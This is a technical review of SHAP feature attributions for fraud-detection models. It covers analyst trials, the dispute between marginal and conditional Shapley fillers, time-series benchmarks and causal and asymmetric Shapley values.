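*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer that the retailer's fraud model, a kind of random forest, could not classify with confidence. The researchers chose the sample so that half the payments were fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 200 payments without help from the model, then 200 with its score, and then 300 with the score and the six largest SHAP values. They also reviewed 300 payments with each of two other attribution methods.

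| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine payments declined | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The analysts were most accurate when they saw nothing from the model. With the score alone, they were faster but no more accurate than chance. With SHAP added, they regained most of the lost accuracy and took only a second longer. This is the most favourable result for SHAP in any of the trials, but it is weak because the difference between the score alone and the score with SHAP was not statistically significant. The order of the stages was also fixed, so some of the change could come from practice.

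#### The follow-up

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the trial under more realistic conditions, with the same retailer and the same three analysts, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). In the new trial, 15% of the payments were fraudulent, which was the true rate among payments sent for review. Each condition had 500 payments, and analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues describe the accuracy gain in the first trial as statistically significant, although Jesus and colleagues' own tests had not found it significant.

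The follow-up also included sham explanations, which showed either features picked at random or features that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. If real SHAP values help because of their content, they should help more than the sham explanations.

Accuracy is a poor measure at a fraud rate of 15%, since approving every payment would be 85% accurate. The researchers therefore estimated the cost of each mistake. They set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the payment's value, and the cost of a declined genuine payment at 0.8 times its value to allow for the chance of losing the sale and the customer's later purchases. They expressed the total cost as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in.

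| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

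SHAP did not significantly change the quality of the analysts' decisions, and the sham explanations did about as well. But the analysts took 16 seconds longer per payment with SHAP than with the score alone. The slowdown remained when Amarasinghe and colleagues allowed for differences between analysts and between payment values.

About six of the 16 seconds come from the ten minutes that the researchers added for every payment an analyst passed on. Analysts passed on 3.2% of payments with SHAP and 2.2% with the score alone, a difference that was not itself significant. The order of the explanations may also have affected the times, because the analysts saw SHAP first and the sham explanations last, when they may have learned to skip explanations.

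The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Each condition had about 75 frauds, so the fall in frauds caught from 49% to 38% amounts to about eight payments and could be chance. The retailer employed only the three analysts in the trial, and they got no feedback on their decisions during it, although they would at work.

The three analysts used the explanations in different ways. In interviews afterwards, one said the explanations could point to parts of the data worth a further look. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and worked faster as a result. The third double-checked them and expected to speed up only after coming to trust them. The analysts suggested using the attributions to rearrange the screen so that relevant details would appear together, without scrolling.

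The explanations did make the analysts feel better informed. They rated the information as good for 64% of payments when they saw SHAP explanations and 54% when they saw only the score. They rated it much lower when the explanations were fake, so they could tell sensible features from nonsense, but their decisions were no worse with the fake explanations.

#### A larger trial in 2026

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, one of real card payments and the others covering maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. Participants saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons. The researchers compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ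 in how they fill in absent features.

None of the eight reliably improved accuracy. With marginal SHAP, which draws replacement values for the removed features without regard to the features kept, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 times the odds without an explanation. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 1.09, which includes no effect and at most a small benefit.

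With conditional SHAP, which replaces missing features with values that fit the ones kept, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times those without an explanation. With marginal SHAP, they were 1.11 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers warn of automation bias, in which people rely more on a system without making better decisions. A fraud team is worse off with explanations that make analysts more confident in the same mistakes than with no explanations at all.

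This trial has far more data than the earlier ones, but it pools fraud with other kinds of risk, and most of the participants were not fraud analysts. The average effect could hide a benefit for professionals working on fraud.

#### Why the explanations may not have helped

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that an explanation can improve a decision only if it provides information that the person lacks or would fail to use. Its analysis of earlier experiments found that explanations could greatly help people spot deceptive text, but could barely help them judge whether a text was positive or negative. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their fraud model relied on the same signals as the analysts. If so, listing those signals would give the analysts more to read without adding useful information.

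The results could be different for long histories, since all of these trials used tabular models and none showed analysts SHAP values for separate events. An analyst can scan the details of one payment in a minute, but might never scroll back through 286 events to find a password change, so TimeSHAP could save time. A fair trial would compare it with something simpler, such as a list of the account's recent settings changes, which would also have shown the password change.

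### Whether agreement with experts shows faithfulness

Fraud experts recognised the patterns in the attributions, and Bento and colleagues count this as support for both their method and their model. Jacovi and Goldberg would call it evidence of plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. They insist on separating plausibility from faithfulness, since an explanation can have either without the other. An explanation that is convincing but wrong is dangerous because a bank might defend blocking an account by citing a familiar takeover pattern when the model had responded to something else.

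A team can also make the opposite error and reject a correct explanation. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that when a model relies on something strange, a faithful explanation of it will look strange too. The model in the earlier example had learned to use whether transaction numbers were odd or even. Correct attributions would rank the transaction number near the top, and a team that judged explanations by expert opinion would reject them and lose its best chance of finding the fault.

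Written explanations make this harder to notice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that fluent but unfaithful explanations of language models can hide spurious correlations. In the money-mule system, domain experts periodically rate the texts, and the designers treat these ratings as a way to monitor fidelity. An expert may well catch a text that contradicts the customer's data, but nobody can tell from reading it whether the SHAP values it is based on match what the model does.

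The match in the 286-event history is some evidence that the attributions are not pure noise. TimeSHAP computes its values from the model's scores without input from experts, and noise would be unlikely to put almost all the credit on the last few events of such a long history. But the familiar pattern includes a settings change, a login and a payment, and experts could have recognised it even if the login or the first payment had ranked highest. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence for the particular ranking, and weaker still for the figure of 0.48. The researchers also chose which two alerts to present.

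The age result shows another limit. Experts had a plausible explanation for the high attribution, since older clients are more vulnerable to fraud, but the audit still found a problem.

Better decisions by analysts wouldn't prove that SHAP's explanations are faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with its reasoning. Likewise, the disappointing trials don't prove that SHAP's explanations are unfaithful. The retailer's analysts may have seen accurate explanations of a model that had learned only patterns they already knew. In the 2026 trial, explanations that scored better on standard measures of faithfulness did not seem clearer to participants or make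 them more confident.

Faithfulness means that the attributions match how the model behaves, so testing it requires running the model again. For the 286-event history, a team could replace the settings change with a routine login and check whether the score falls below 0.84.

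## Correlated features: explaining the model or explaining the data

A team that replaces a settings change with a routine login has to choose between a login from any customer and one that fits the rest of the history. The same choice arises in every coalition that SHAP scores. Marginal SHAP draws the absent inputs from the background data regardless of the inputs kept, while conditional SHAP draws values that fit the kept inputs. The two methods give the same attributions when the inputs are independent, but fraud inputs rarely are. For example, a card with many payments in the last hour usually also has a high total spend for that hour.

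### One score, two explanations

Suppose a model receives two columns but uses only one. Let $x_1$ be the number of payments on the card in the last hour and $x_2$ the amount spent in that hour. Both are standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. The model's score is $f = 2x_1$, which averages 0. The alert has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, so it scores 2.

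The methods disagree about only one coalition, the one that keeps the amount and needs a filler for the count. Marginal SHAP draws the count from all payments. Its average is 0, so the expected score is 0. Conditional SHAP draws the count only from payments with $x_2 = 1$. For standardised normal variables with correlation $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = x_2] = \rho\,x_2,$$

so the average count is 0.9 and the expected score is 1.8.

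| Inputs kept | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None (base value) | 0 | 0 |
| Count | 2 | 2 |
| Amount | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both (actual score) | 2 | 2 |

Averaging over the two orders gives the marginal SHAP values:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(2-0)+(2-0)] = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(0-0)+(2-2)] = 0.$$

The conditional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(2-0)+(2-1.8)] = 1.1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(1.8-0)+(2-2)] = 0.9.$$

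Both pairs add up to 2, but conditional SHAP gives 45% of the credit to a column that the model never uses.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general conditional formula for a linear model with two standardised inputs and weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2x_2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_1x_2 - \beta_2x_1).$$

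A payment with an average count, $x_1 = 0$, and a high amount, $x_2 = 1$, gets an average score of 0, but the formula attributes −0.9 to the count and 0.9 to the amount. A high amount usually goes with many payments, so it raises the expected score, and the average count then brings it back down. A waterfall plot would show a red bar for the amount, although the score would be the same for any amount.

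### The case for marginal SHAP

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal rule by treating the model's inputs as causes of its output. They distinguish a fact about the customer from the number entered into the model. Customers who make more payments usually spend more, but anyone running the model can change the payment count without changing the amount. To measure the count's effect on the score, one sets it to the alert's value and lets the other inputs vary as they normally do. This is the marginal rule, and it requires no knowledge of what causes what among customers.

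Janzing and colleagues think that Lundberg and Lee's marginal approximation was right, and that it is a mistake to try to improve it by choosing filler values that fit the other features.

Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional SHAP because it can credit features that a model doesn't use. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP also credited the other seven. If a bank had promised to keep a feature out of its model, such values could make it look as if the bank had broken its promise.

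Shapley's dummy condition doesn't prevent this, because the amount changes a coalition's value from 0 to 1.8 under the conditional rule. Sundararajan and Najmi want the condition to apply to the model's function itself, and marginal SHAP meets that stricter requirement.

They also show how conditional SHAP can fail when data are sparse. Suppose a team estimates the conditional averages from the data rows that match the kept values exactly, and every value in the alert is unique, such as an amount to the cent and a new device identifier. No other row matches the alert on any column, so the first column added gets the whole difference between the alert's score and the base value. Averaged over all orders, every column gets the same SHAP value, whatever the model does. Averaging over similar rows instead of identical ones avoids this, but in the diabetes data the SHAP values changed with how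 similar the rows had to be.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two methods on linear models. They defined the correct attribution as a feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly what marginal SHAP returns for a linear model. Marginal SHAP therefore came closer to the correct attributions, and the experiment shows how far apart the two methods can be but not which one to prefer.

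### The case for conditional SHAP

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from Lundberg and Lee's original, conditional definition and regard marginal fillers as a poor way to estimate it. In their simulations, KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent but did worse than their conditional methods as the correlation rose. They treated the conditional values as the truth, so this comparison also favours the approach they advocate.

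A stronger argument is that marginal SHAP can run the model on histories that cannot occur. Suppose each payment in a history carries a running count of the card's payments that day. Let $C$ be 1 if the latest count is high, and let $E$ be 1 if the history contains earlier payments. A high count requires earlier payments, so no real history has $C = 1$ and $E = 0$. Suppose the log-odds of fraud are $-4 + 3C$ for every possible history. The alert has $C = E = 1$ and scores −1. The background is a customer making a first payment, with $C = E = 0$ and a score of −4.

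To score the coalition that keeps only the count, marginal SHAP removes the earlier payments. The model then receives a history with many payments today and no earlier payment. Call its score for this impossible history $u$. The SHAP values are

$$\phi_C = \frac{u+7}{2}, \qquad \phi_E = -\frac{u+1}{2}.$$

| Score of the impossible history, $u$ | SHAP value of the count | SHAP value of the earlier payments |
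|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | −2 |

Training puts no direct constraint on $u$, and no test on real payments can reveal it. Three models could score every customer identically and still get these three explanations. Conditional SHAP avoids the problem because any filler consistent with a high count includes earlier payments, so that coalition scores −1 whatever $u$ is.

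Rozenfeld, who works at the bank Capital One, accepts that marginal SHAP runs models on impossible inputs, such as a driver's licence held by someone too young to drive. He considers this a practical problem that users can often fix at least partly. The marginal values are accurate about the function, since $u$ is what the model would return. That could matter if a delayed data feed dropped the earlier payments. But this accuracy is a poor reason to tell an investigator that a customer's earlier payments lowered the score by 2.

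#### Evidence from outlier detection

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) measured how often such inputs spoil an explanation. The experiment used 10,000 synthetic cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, all the features clustered around the same value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features clustered around the opposite value from the rest. An outlier detector separated the two kinds perfectly. An explanation of an outlier counted as correct if those five features had the five largest SHAP values.

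About a quarter of marginal SHAP's explanations were wrong when the features had very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Marginal SHAP had combined parts of two ordinary cases, one near 0 and one near 1, and so created new outliers, which the detector flagged because of the filled-in values themselves. Fraud models are open to the same problem because they also look for unusual combinations, and a mix of two honest customers' data can look like an account takeover.

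The conditional method had an advantage a fraud team would lack, because the researchers had written the formulas that generated the data and could draw perfect fillers from them.

#### Hidden use of a sensitive feature

Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict income from census data, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when a person's recorded sex changed. The new model made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. Marginal SHAP gave sex zero importance in the new model, while conditional SHAP gave similar attributions for both models. The researchers conclude that marginal SHAP can hide bias that affects a model's predictions through other features.

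Conditional SHAP credits sex because other columns reveal it, whether or not the model uses sex directly. Sundararajan and Najmi count this same property as a fault. A conditional value for the customer's age therefore doesn't show that a fraud model uses age, and a marginal value of zero can't replace a bias audit like the one Bento and colleagues ran.

#### Finding fillers that fit

Nobody knows the conditional distribution of real payments, so every conditional method has to estimate it. Aas and colleagues tried one method that assumes the features are jointly normal. Another, a Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's own distribution and assumes normality only for how the features depend on each other. Their empirical method gives more weight to training rows that resemble the alert on the kept features. The empirical method worked well with up to about three kept features, and the two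 methods that assume normality did better with more.

Frye and colleagues trained one neural network to generate fillers and another to predict the model's score directly from the kept features. The second was more accurate and needed about a tenth as many runs of the model, but a team must retrain it for every model they want to explain. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tables instead. Any method's errors become part of the explanation, and they are likely to be largest for the most unusual payments, because the method has few similar rows to learn from.

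Some researchers look for a compromise between marginal and conditional values. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, argue that conditional values depend too much on the data distribution and can mislead. They keep the marginal approach but run the model only on realistic inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) considers multiplying each score by the probability density of the input, so that impossible inputs contribute nothing. The SHAP values then add up to a difference in density-weighted scores, so an analyst could no longer add them to the base value to get the alert's score.

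### Which question each method answers

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither method is right in general. Marginal SHAP measures how much feeding a value into the model moves the score, while conditional SHAP measures how much knowing that value changes the score we would expect. In the worked example, changing the amount does not affect the score, but someone who knew only the amount would rightly expect a score of 1.8.

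Their example for marginal SHAP is a logistic regression trained on loans from the lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This has to happen in a linear model, because resetting a feature to its average changes the score by exactly its marginal SHAP value. Still, marginal SHAP is the right calculation for a customer who disputes a decision and wants to know which wrong entry to correct. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to know which broken data feeds could affect the scores should use it too.

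In support of conditional SHAP, Chen and colleagues took data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP identified more of the 40, because it also credited genes that the lasso had ignored. A fraud team looking for warning signs to add to its investigators' checklist has a similar aim and doesn't care which of several correlated columns the model chose.

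In the same experiment, applying marginal SHAP to an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features, identified about as many of the genes as the conditional calculation did. Training the elastic net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

Conditional SHAP values describe the data only as well as the model does. Frye and colleagues show that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its conditional values come to measure how well each feature predicts the outcome. The predictions of a fraud model that misses half the fraud are still some distance from the true probabilities, so its conditional values partly reflect the model's errors.

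Not everyone agrees that marginal and conditional SHAP each have their own use. Rozenfeld argues that conditional SHAP is unsound for any purpose because it treats correlation as causation, while *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes the fillers depend on why the features are correlated. Practice also varies. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional definition as standard, but TreeSHAP with background data returns marginal values.

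### Shared credit and grouped columns

Engineered fraud columns often overlap, such as payments in the last one, two and three hours. Suppose the model is still $f = 2x_1$, but nine other columns are exact copies of $x_1$. For the alert with a score of 2, conditional SHAP gives each of the ten columns 0.2, since knowing any one of them determines the rest. If the model also used an unrelated column with a SHAP value of 0.5, that column would rank above each of the ten, although their values add up to 2.

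Marginal SHAP gives the full 2 to the column that the model uses. But training could equally have produced $f = 0.2(x_1 + \dots + x_{10})$, which scores every real payment the same, and then marginal SHAP would also give each column 0.2. The data determine how the columns share credit under conditional SHAP, whereas the split under marginal SHAP depends on how training happened to spread the weight. So a short bar in either kind of plot is weak evidence that a signal doesn't matter.

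*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) finds the same dilution in a Shapley measure of how much each feature improves predictions across a population. If one feature matters and appears as $d$ identical columns, each column gets $1/d$ of the feature's original importance. If one of these columns is dropped and the model retrained, the column's measured importance is zero, because the remaining copies carry the same information. A team that tests columns this way should therefore drop the whole family at once. The paper also considers measures that remove the effect of correlation, but these can require predictions for feature combinations that are rare in the data, which brings back the problem of implausible inputs.

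A team can recover the total by grouping the columns. Aas and colleagues suggest calculating SHAP values for single columns and then adding them up within each cluster of dependent features. A team can also treat the cluster as one input that is either present or absent. In the example with ten copies, both approaches give the group 2. The two results can differ, as TimeSHAP's cell and feature values do, when columns in different groups interact.

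Treating each group as a single input also reduces the disagreement over fillers. If the groups are independent, keeping one gives no information about the others, so marginal and conditional SHAP give the same answer. When the count and the amount are combined into one input, both methods attribute 2 to it. Grouping the running count with the earlier payments also prevents the impossible history, because the two are always kept or replaced together.

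Grouping correlated columns loses detail, since a group's value doesn't show which column the model used. Real columns also rarely fall into clean groups. The amount spent may be correlated with the number of payments, the merchant and the time of day, and a team that merged all columns with any correlation could end up with one group that accounts for the whole score.

### Realistic replacement in time series

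Neighbouring events in a history depend on one another and on the features within them. Two papers from late 2026 test how this affects Shapley explanations, but neither includes fraud data or an LSTM.

#### GRAIL

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides a signal into named regions, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and treats each region as a group of features such as its level, trend and peak. Fixed facts such as the patient's age are separate inputs on the same scale. When a feature is absent, a generator redraws its region as a realistic piece of signal. The credits are Owen values, a version of Shapley values that averages only over orders in which the members of a group join one after another.

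The researchers tested GRAIL on two kinds of synthetic signal, two sets of heartbeats and two sets of industrial sensor readings, using 20 to 100 cases from each. They removed inputs one at a time and calculated the rank correlation between each input's credit and the model's response. They did this once with realistic redrawn values in place of the removed inputs and once with replacements that did not have to look realistic.

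| Data | GRAIL, realistic | TimeSHAP, realistic | GRAIL, unrealistic | TimeSHAP, unrealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.872 | −0.303 | −0.184 | 0.550 |
| Synthetic with fixed facts | 0.921 | 0.566 | 0.219 | 0.316 |
| Heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.591 | 0.374 | 0.440 |
| Heartbeats with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.437 | 0.535 | 0.561 |
| Sensor readings (FordA) | 0.864 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.386 |
| Sensor readings (Wafer) | 0.542 | 0.039 | −0.079 | −0.022 |

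GRAIL beat TimeSHAP on all six datasets when the test used realistic replacements, but lost on all six when the test didn't. Each method does better when the test removes evidence the same way the method does. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the replacement rule used to compute it.

GRAIL's fillers are also less conditional than they appear. By default, it draws an absent feature's value without regard to the features kept, and only the shape of the redrawn region has to be realistic. Switching to conditional draws left the regions' credits unchanged to within rounding error. These calculations keep or remove each region as a whole, so an absent feature has no kept neighbour in its own region to fit. In a bank history, the same design could insert a normal login that contradicts the events around it.

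The generator's uncertainty estimates were badly calibrated, even on data where GRAIL had its best faithfulness scores. The share of held-out observations that fell within its predicted ranges was far from what it should have been. The full method took 17.9 seconds per heartbeat. A network trained to imitate it was about a thousand times faster but less faithful, scoring 0.556 on the heartbeats with realistic replacements.

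#### MotionBench-XAI

Real data don't come with correct SHAP values, so *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) uses five synthetic datasets of movement-like signals whose marginal and conditional fillers can be calculated exactly. It trains three types of network and compares ten attribution methods, with time windows, body joints or single cells as inputs. Each method is scored against the correct values for its own kind of filler. The error is 1 minus the correlation between the method's credits and the correct ones, so 0 is perfect.

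These are the errors for time windows on the three datasets without a repeating rhythm.

| Fillers | Normal data | Linked joints | Heavy-tailed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, random draws | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Conditional, autoencoder | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Conditional, flow model | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

A learned generator can work very well or no better than marginal draws, depending on how well it has learned the data. For single cells, the autoencoder's advantage over marginal draws disappeared.

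The table doesn't show that marginal SHAP is the worse explanation. Much of its error is sampling noise, because the method averaged only five random draws. When the gaps were filled with zeros, the exact average in these datasets, the marginal error on the normal data was 0.00. The same explanation had an error of 0.25 when graded against the conditional values. Papillon and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks graded every method this way and so penalised marginal methods for estimating a different quantity. Their own correct values are also slightly unusual, because they come from scoring one average filler, whereas SHAP averages the scores of many fillers.

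The researchers conclude that the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of fillers. Their main example is a walking signal with linked joints, where the autoencoder's error was 0.87 for time windows and 0.22 for joints. A repeating stride puts the same information in every window, so the conditional credits, like those of the ten copied columns, are almost equal and differ too little to rank well. The marginal method's error on that signal was 0.16 for both windows and joints, so the conclusion applies mainly to conditional SHAP. A bank customer who makes the same payments every week could produce a similar result.

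The two usual tests gave different results on real recordings. For models that predict the severity of Parkinson's disease from a patient's walk, marginal draws ranked first among the methods for time windows on one test, but filling with the average scored better on the other.

The benchmark has at most 68 inputs per case, and its exact answers don't yet cover discrete events such as logins and payments. Its practical advice still applies to fraud histories. Before using conditional SHAP, a team should hide some known events and check how well the generator restores them. If it restores them badly, Papillon and colleagues recommend marginal fillers.

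## The view that causal claims need a causal model

Suppose an analyst notes that a new device caused the alert. This could mean that the device entry in the model's input moved the score, that the customer's change of device moved it, or that the change of device led to the fraud. People who hold that causal claims need a causal model accept that SHAP bears on the first claim. They say the other two require assumptions about what affects what outside the model, which SHAP values don't provide.

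The earlier large payment from a new device shows how the claims differ. Its log-odds are $f = -4 + A + N + 2AN$, so it scores 0. Changing only the device entry to "familiar" would lower the score by 3. Suppose, though, that enrolling a new phone lets a thief lift the account's payment limit, so that half of the payments from new devices are large and hardly any from familiar devices are. If this payment had come from a familiar device, it would probably have been small too, and the score would have been 4 lower. Neither change in score shows whether the theft would still have happened, because $f$ has no term for that.

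In causal inference, $do(X_i = x)$ means setting feature $X_i$ to $x$ by intervention, as opposed to observing that it equals $x$. Let $Y$ be 1 if fraud occurs and 0 if not.

| Claim | What has to change | What a team needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the entry changes the score | $f$ with one entry replaced | The model |
| Changing the fact changes the score | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_i = x)]$ | The model, and a causal model of its inputs |
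| Changing the fact changes whether fraud occurs | $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = x)]$ | A causal model of fraud, or an experiment |

### A new device as a symptom

Suppose that thieves who have taken over an account make 100 of 10,000 payments, and customers make the rest.

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| Familiar device | 10 | 9,405 | 0.1% |

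A model trained on this column alone scores payments at 15.4% or 0.1%. When a payment comes from a new device and the background is a familiar device, SHAP attributes the whole difference in score to the device. This is correct because the model uses no other input.

The bank then forbids payments from new devices. If the thieves respond by controlling the customer's own phone remotely, every payment scores 0.1%, down from an average of 1%. All 100 thefts still go ahead, because the new device was only a symptom of the takeover.

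Alternatively, thieves who can't use their own devices may give up, in which case the ban prevents 90 frauds. Both possibilities fit the table above and give the same training data, model and SHAP values, so the bank can't tell from the SHAP values which one is true, however carefully it computes them.

A symptom is still a good reason to open an alert, since an analyst only needs evidence that a takeover has happened. The difference between a symptom and a cause matters when a team tries to prevent fraud rather than detect it, or tells a customer what to do differently.

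### The reply that marginal SHAP is already causal

Janzing and colleagues have already defended marginal SHAP on causal grounds, arguing that a model's inputs cause its output. Their argument is sound for the claim about the entry, but they acknowledge that it concerns only a technical system of inputs and output. In the world outside the computer, they note, the attribute that the model predicts may cause the features. In fraud detection, for example, a takeover can lead to a new device.

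Even the effect of changing only the entry can differ from its SHAP value. The device has a SHAP value of 2, but correcting the entry would lower the model's output by 3. A customer who asks what correcting a wrong entry would do should therefore get the result of rerunning the model with that entry corrected.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that marginal values support causal reasoning only if we assume that features can change independently. That assumption fails for a customer's payment count and spending. Rozenfeld, who defends marginal SHAP, agrees that a model has no information about which of its features affect which. He expects any method that relies only on a model and its data to fail in some cases, and he welcomes attempts to add causal information, even as assumptions.

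### Causal Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values*, by Tom Heskes and colleagues, addresses the claim that changing a fact changes the score. The Shapley formula stays the same, and the value function becomes

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\,].$$

An intervention sets the kept inputs to their real values, and the absent inputs change if the kept ones affect them. In the example with the payment limit, a new device makes half of the payments large, while the amount has no effect on the device. Keeping only the device therefore gives a score of −3 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of −1.5. Keeping only the amount gives −3, as before.

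If the device comes first, it raises the score from −4 to −1.5. Heskes and colleagues split this change in two. The direct effect is the change from −4 to −3 when the device switches and the amounts stay the same. The indirect effect is the further change from −3 to −1.5 as the amounts respond. If the amount comes first, it adds 1, and the device then adds 3, all of it direct because the amount is already fixed. Averaged over the two orders, the device gets 2.75 (2 direct and 0.75 indirect) and the amount gets 1.25.

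Marginal SHAP gives the device 2, which is the direct part alone. This is true in general, because marginal fillers never respond to anything.

In the earlier example, a model computed its score $f = 2x_1$ from the number of payments in an hour and ignored the amount spent, and the correlation between the two features was 0.9. The causal values depend on what causes that correlation, which is why the dispute over correlated features was so hard to settle.

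| Why the count and the amount go together | Count | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| More payments raise the amount spent | 2 | 0 |
| Something else, such as a stolen card, raises both | 2 | 0 |
| A plan to spend more leads to more payments | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The first two rows match the marginal values, and the last matches the conditional ones. All three rows fit the same data and model. *Null importance* similarly argues that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the value function, so a zero for the amount can reflect either the formula or the customers.

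Heskes and colleagues tried the method on an XGBoost model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating season as a possible cause of the weather. They compared a day in October with a day in December, both at about 13 °C and both with just over 6,000 predicted rentals. The marginal SHAP values were almost the same for the two days and attributed the predictions mainly to temperature. The causal values also attributed part of the predictions to season, so they differed between the cool autumn day and the mild winter one.

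#### What the user has to supply

A complete causal model of a bank's data is unattainable, so Heskes and colleagues require only partial causal information. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the features in each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package for R and Python that requires the same information. Even a complete causal structure may not be enough, because some effects can't be calculated from observed data.

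*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the causal graph from the data so that the user does not have to supply it. It then weights the attributions by the estimated strength of each feature's effect on the target. The attributions therefore depend on the learning algorithm's assumptions. An obvious difficulty arises when an account takeover causes both a new device and a large payment but no column records the takeover, because it would then look as if one led to the other.

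### Asymmetric Shapley values

Sometimes a team knows only that one thing came before another. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use such knowledge by changing the average over orders. If $\pi$ is an order in which inputs can join, and $w(\pi)$ is the weight it receives, the value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{inputs before } i \text{, and } i) - v(\text{inputs before } i)\bigr].$$

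Ordinary Shapley values weight all orders of the inputs equally, but this method gives zero weight to orders that put a known effect before its cause. The values still add up to the score, but two inputs that contribute equally to every coalition can get different credit.

Suppose the customer's records show that someone enrolled the device before making the payment. The only remaining order then adds the device first, which raises the score from −4 to −3, and the amount second, which raises it from −3 to 0. The values that respect this order are 1 for the device and 3 for the amount, whereas ordinary SHAP gives 2 to each.

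| Fillers and orders | Device | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Amount ignores the device, both orders | 2 | 2 |
| Amount ignores the device, device first | 1 | 3 |
| Amount responds to the device, both orders | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Amount responds to the device, device first | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Putting the device first halves its credit if the device has no effect on the amount, because the whole joint term then goes to the amount. If the device does affect the amount, the device gets most of the credit. So knowing the order is of very little use without also knowing how strongly the earlier event affects the later one.

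#### Is order in time enough?

Order in time rules out some explanations, since a payment can't cause an earlier enrolment, but it doesn't show that the enrolment caused anything. A takeover may lead to both events without the device influencing the amount. The values should then be 1 and 3, but Frye and colleagues draw fillers that fit the kept inputs, so their method would give 2.5 and 1.5 if half of the payments from new devices were large. Heskes and colleagues criticise the method for crediting a feature for a correlation that a hidden cause produced.

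The order of timestamps in a log can also differ from the causal order. A thief may decide to steal a large sum and enrol a phone for that purpose. The enrolment then has an earlier timestamp than the theft, even though the planned amount led to the enrolment.

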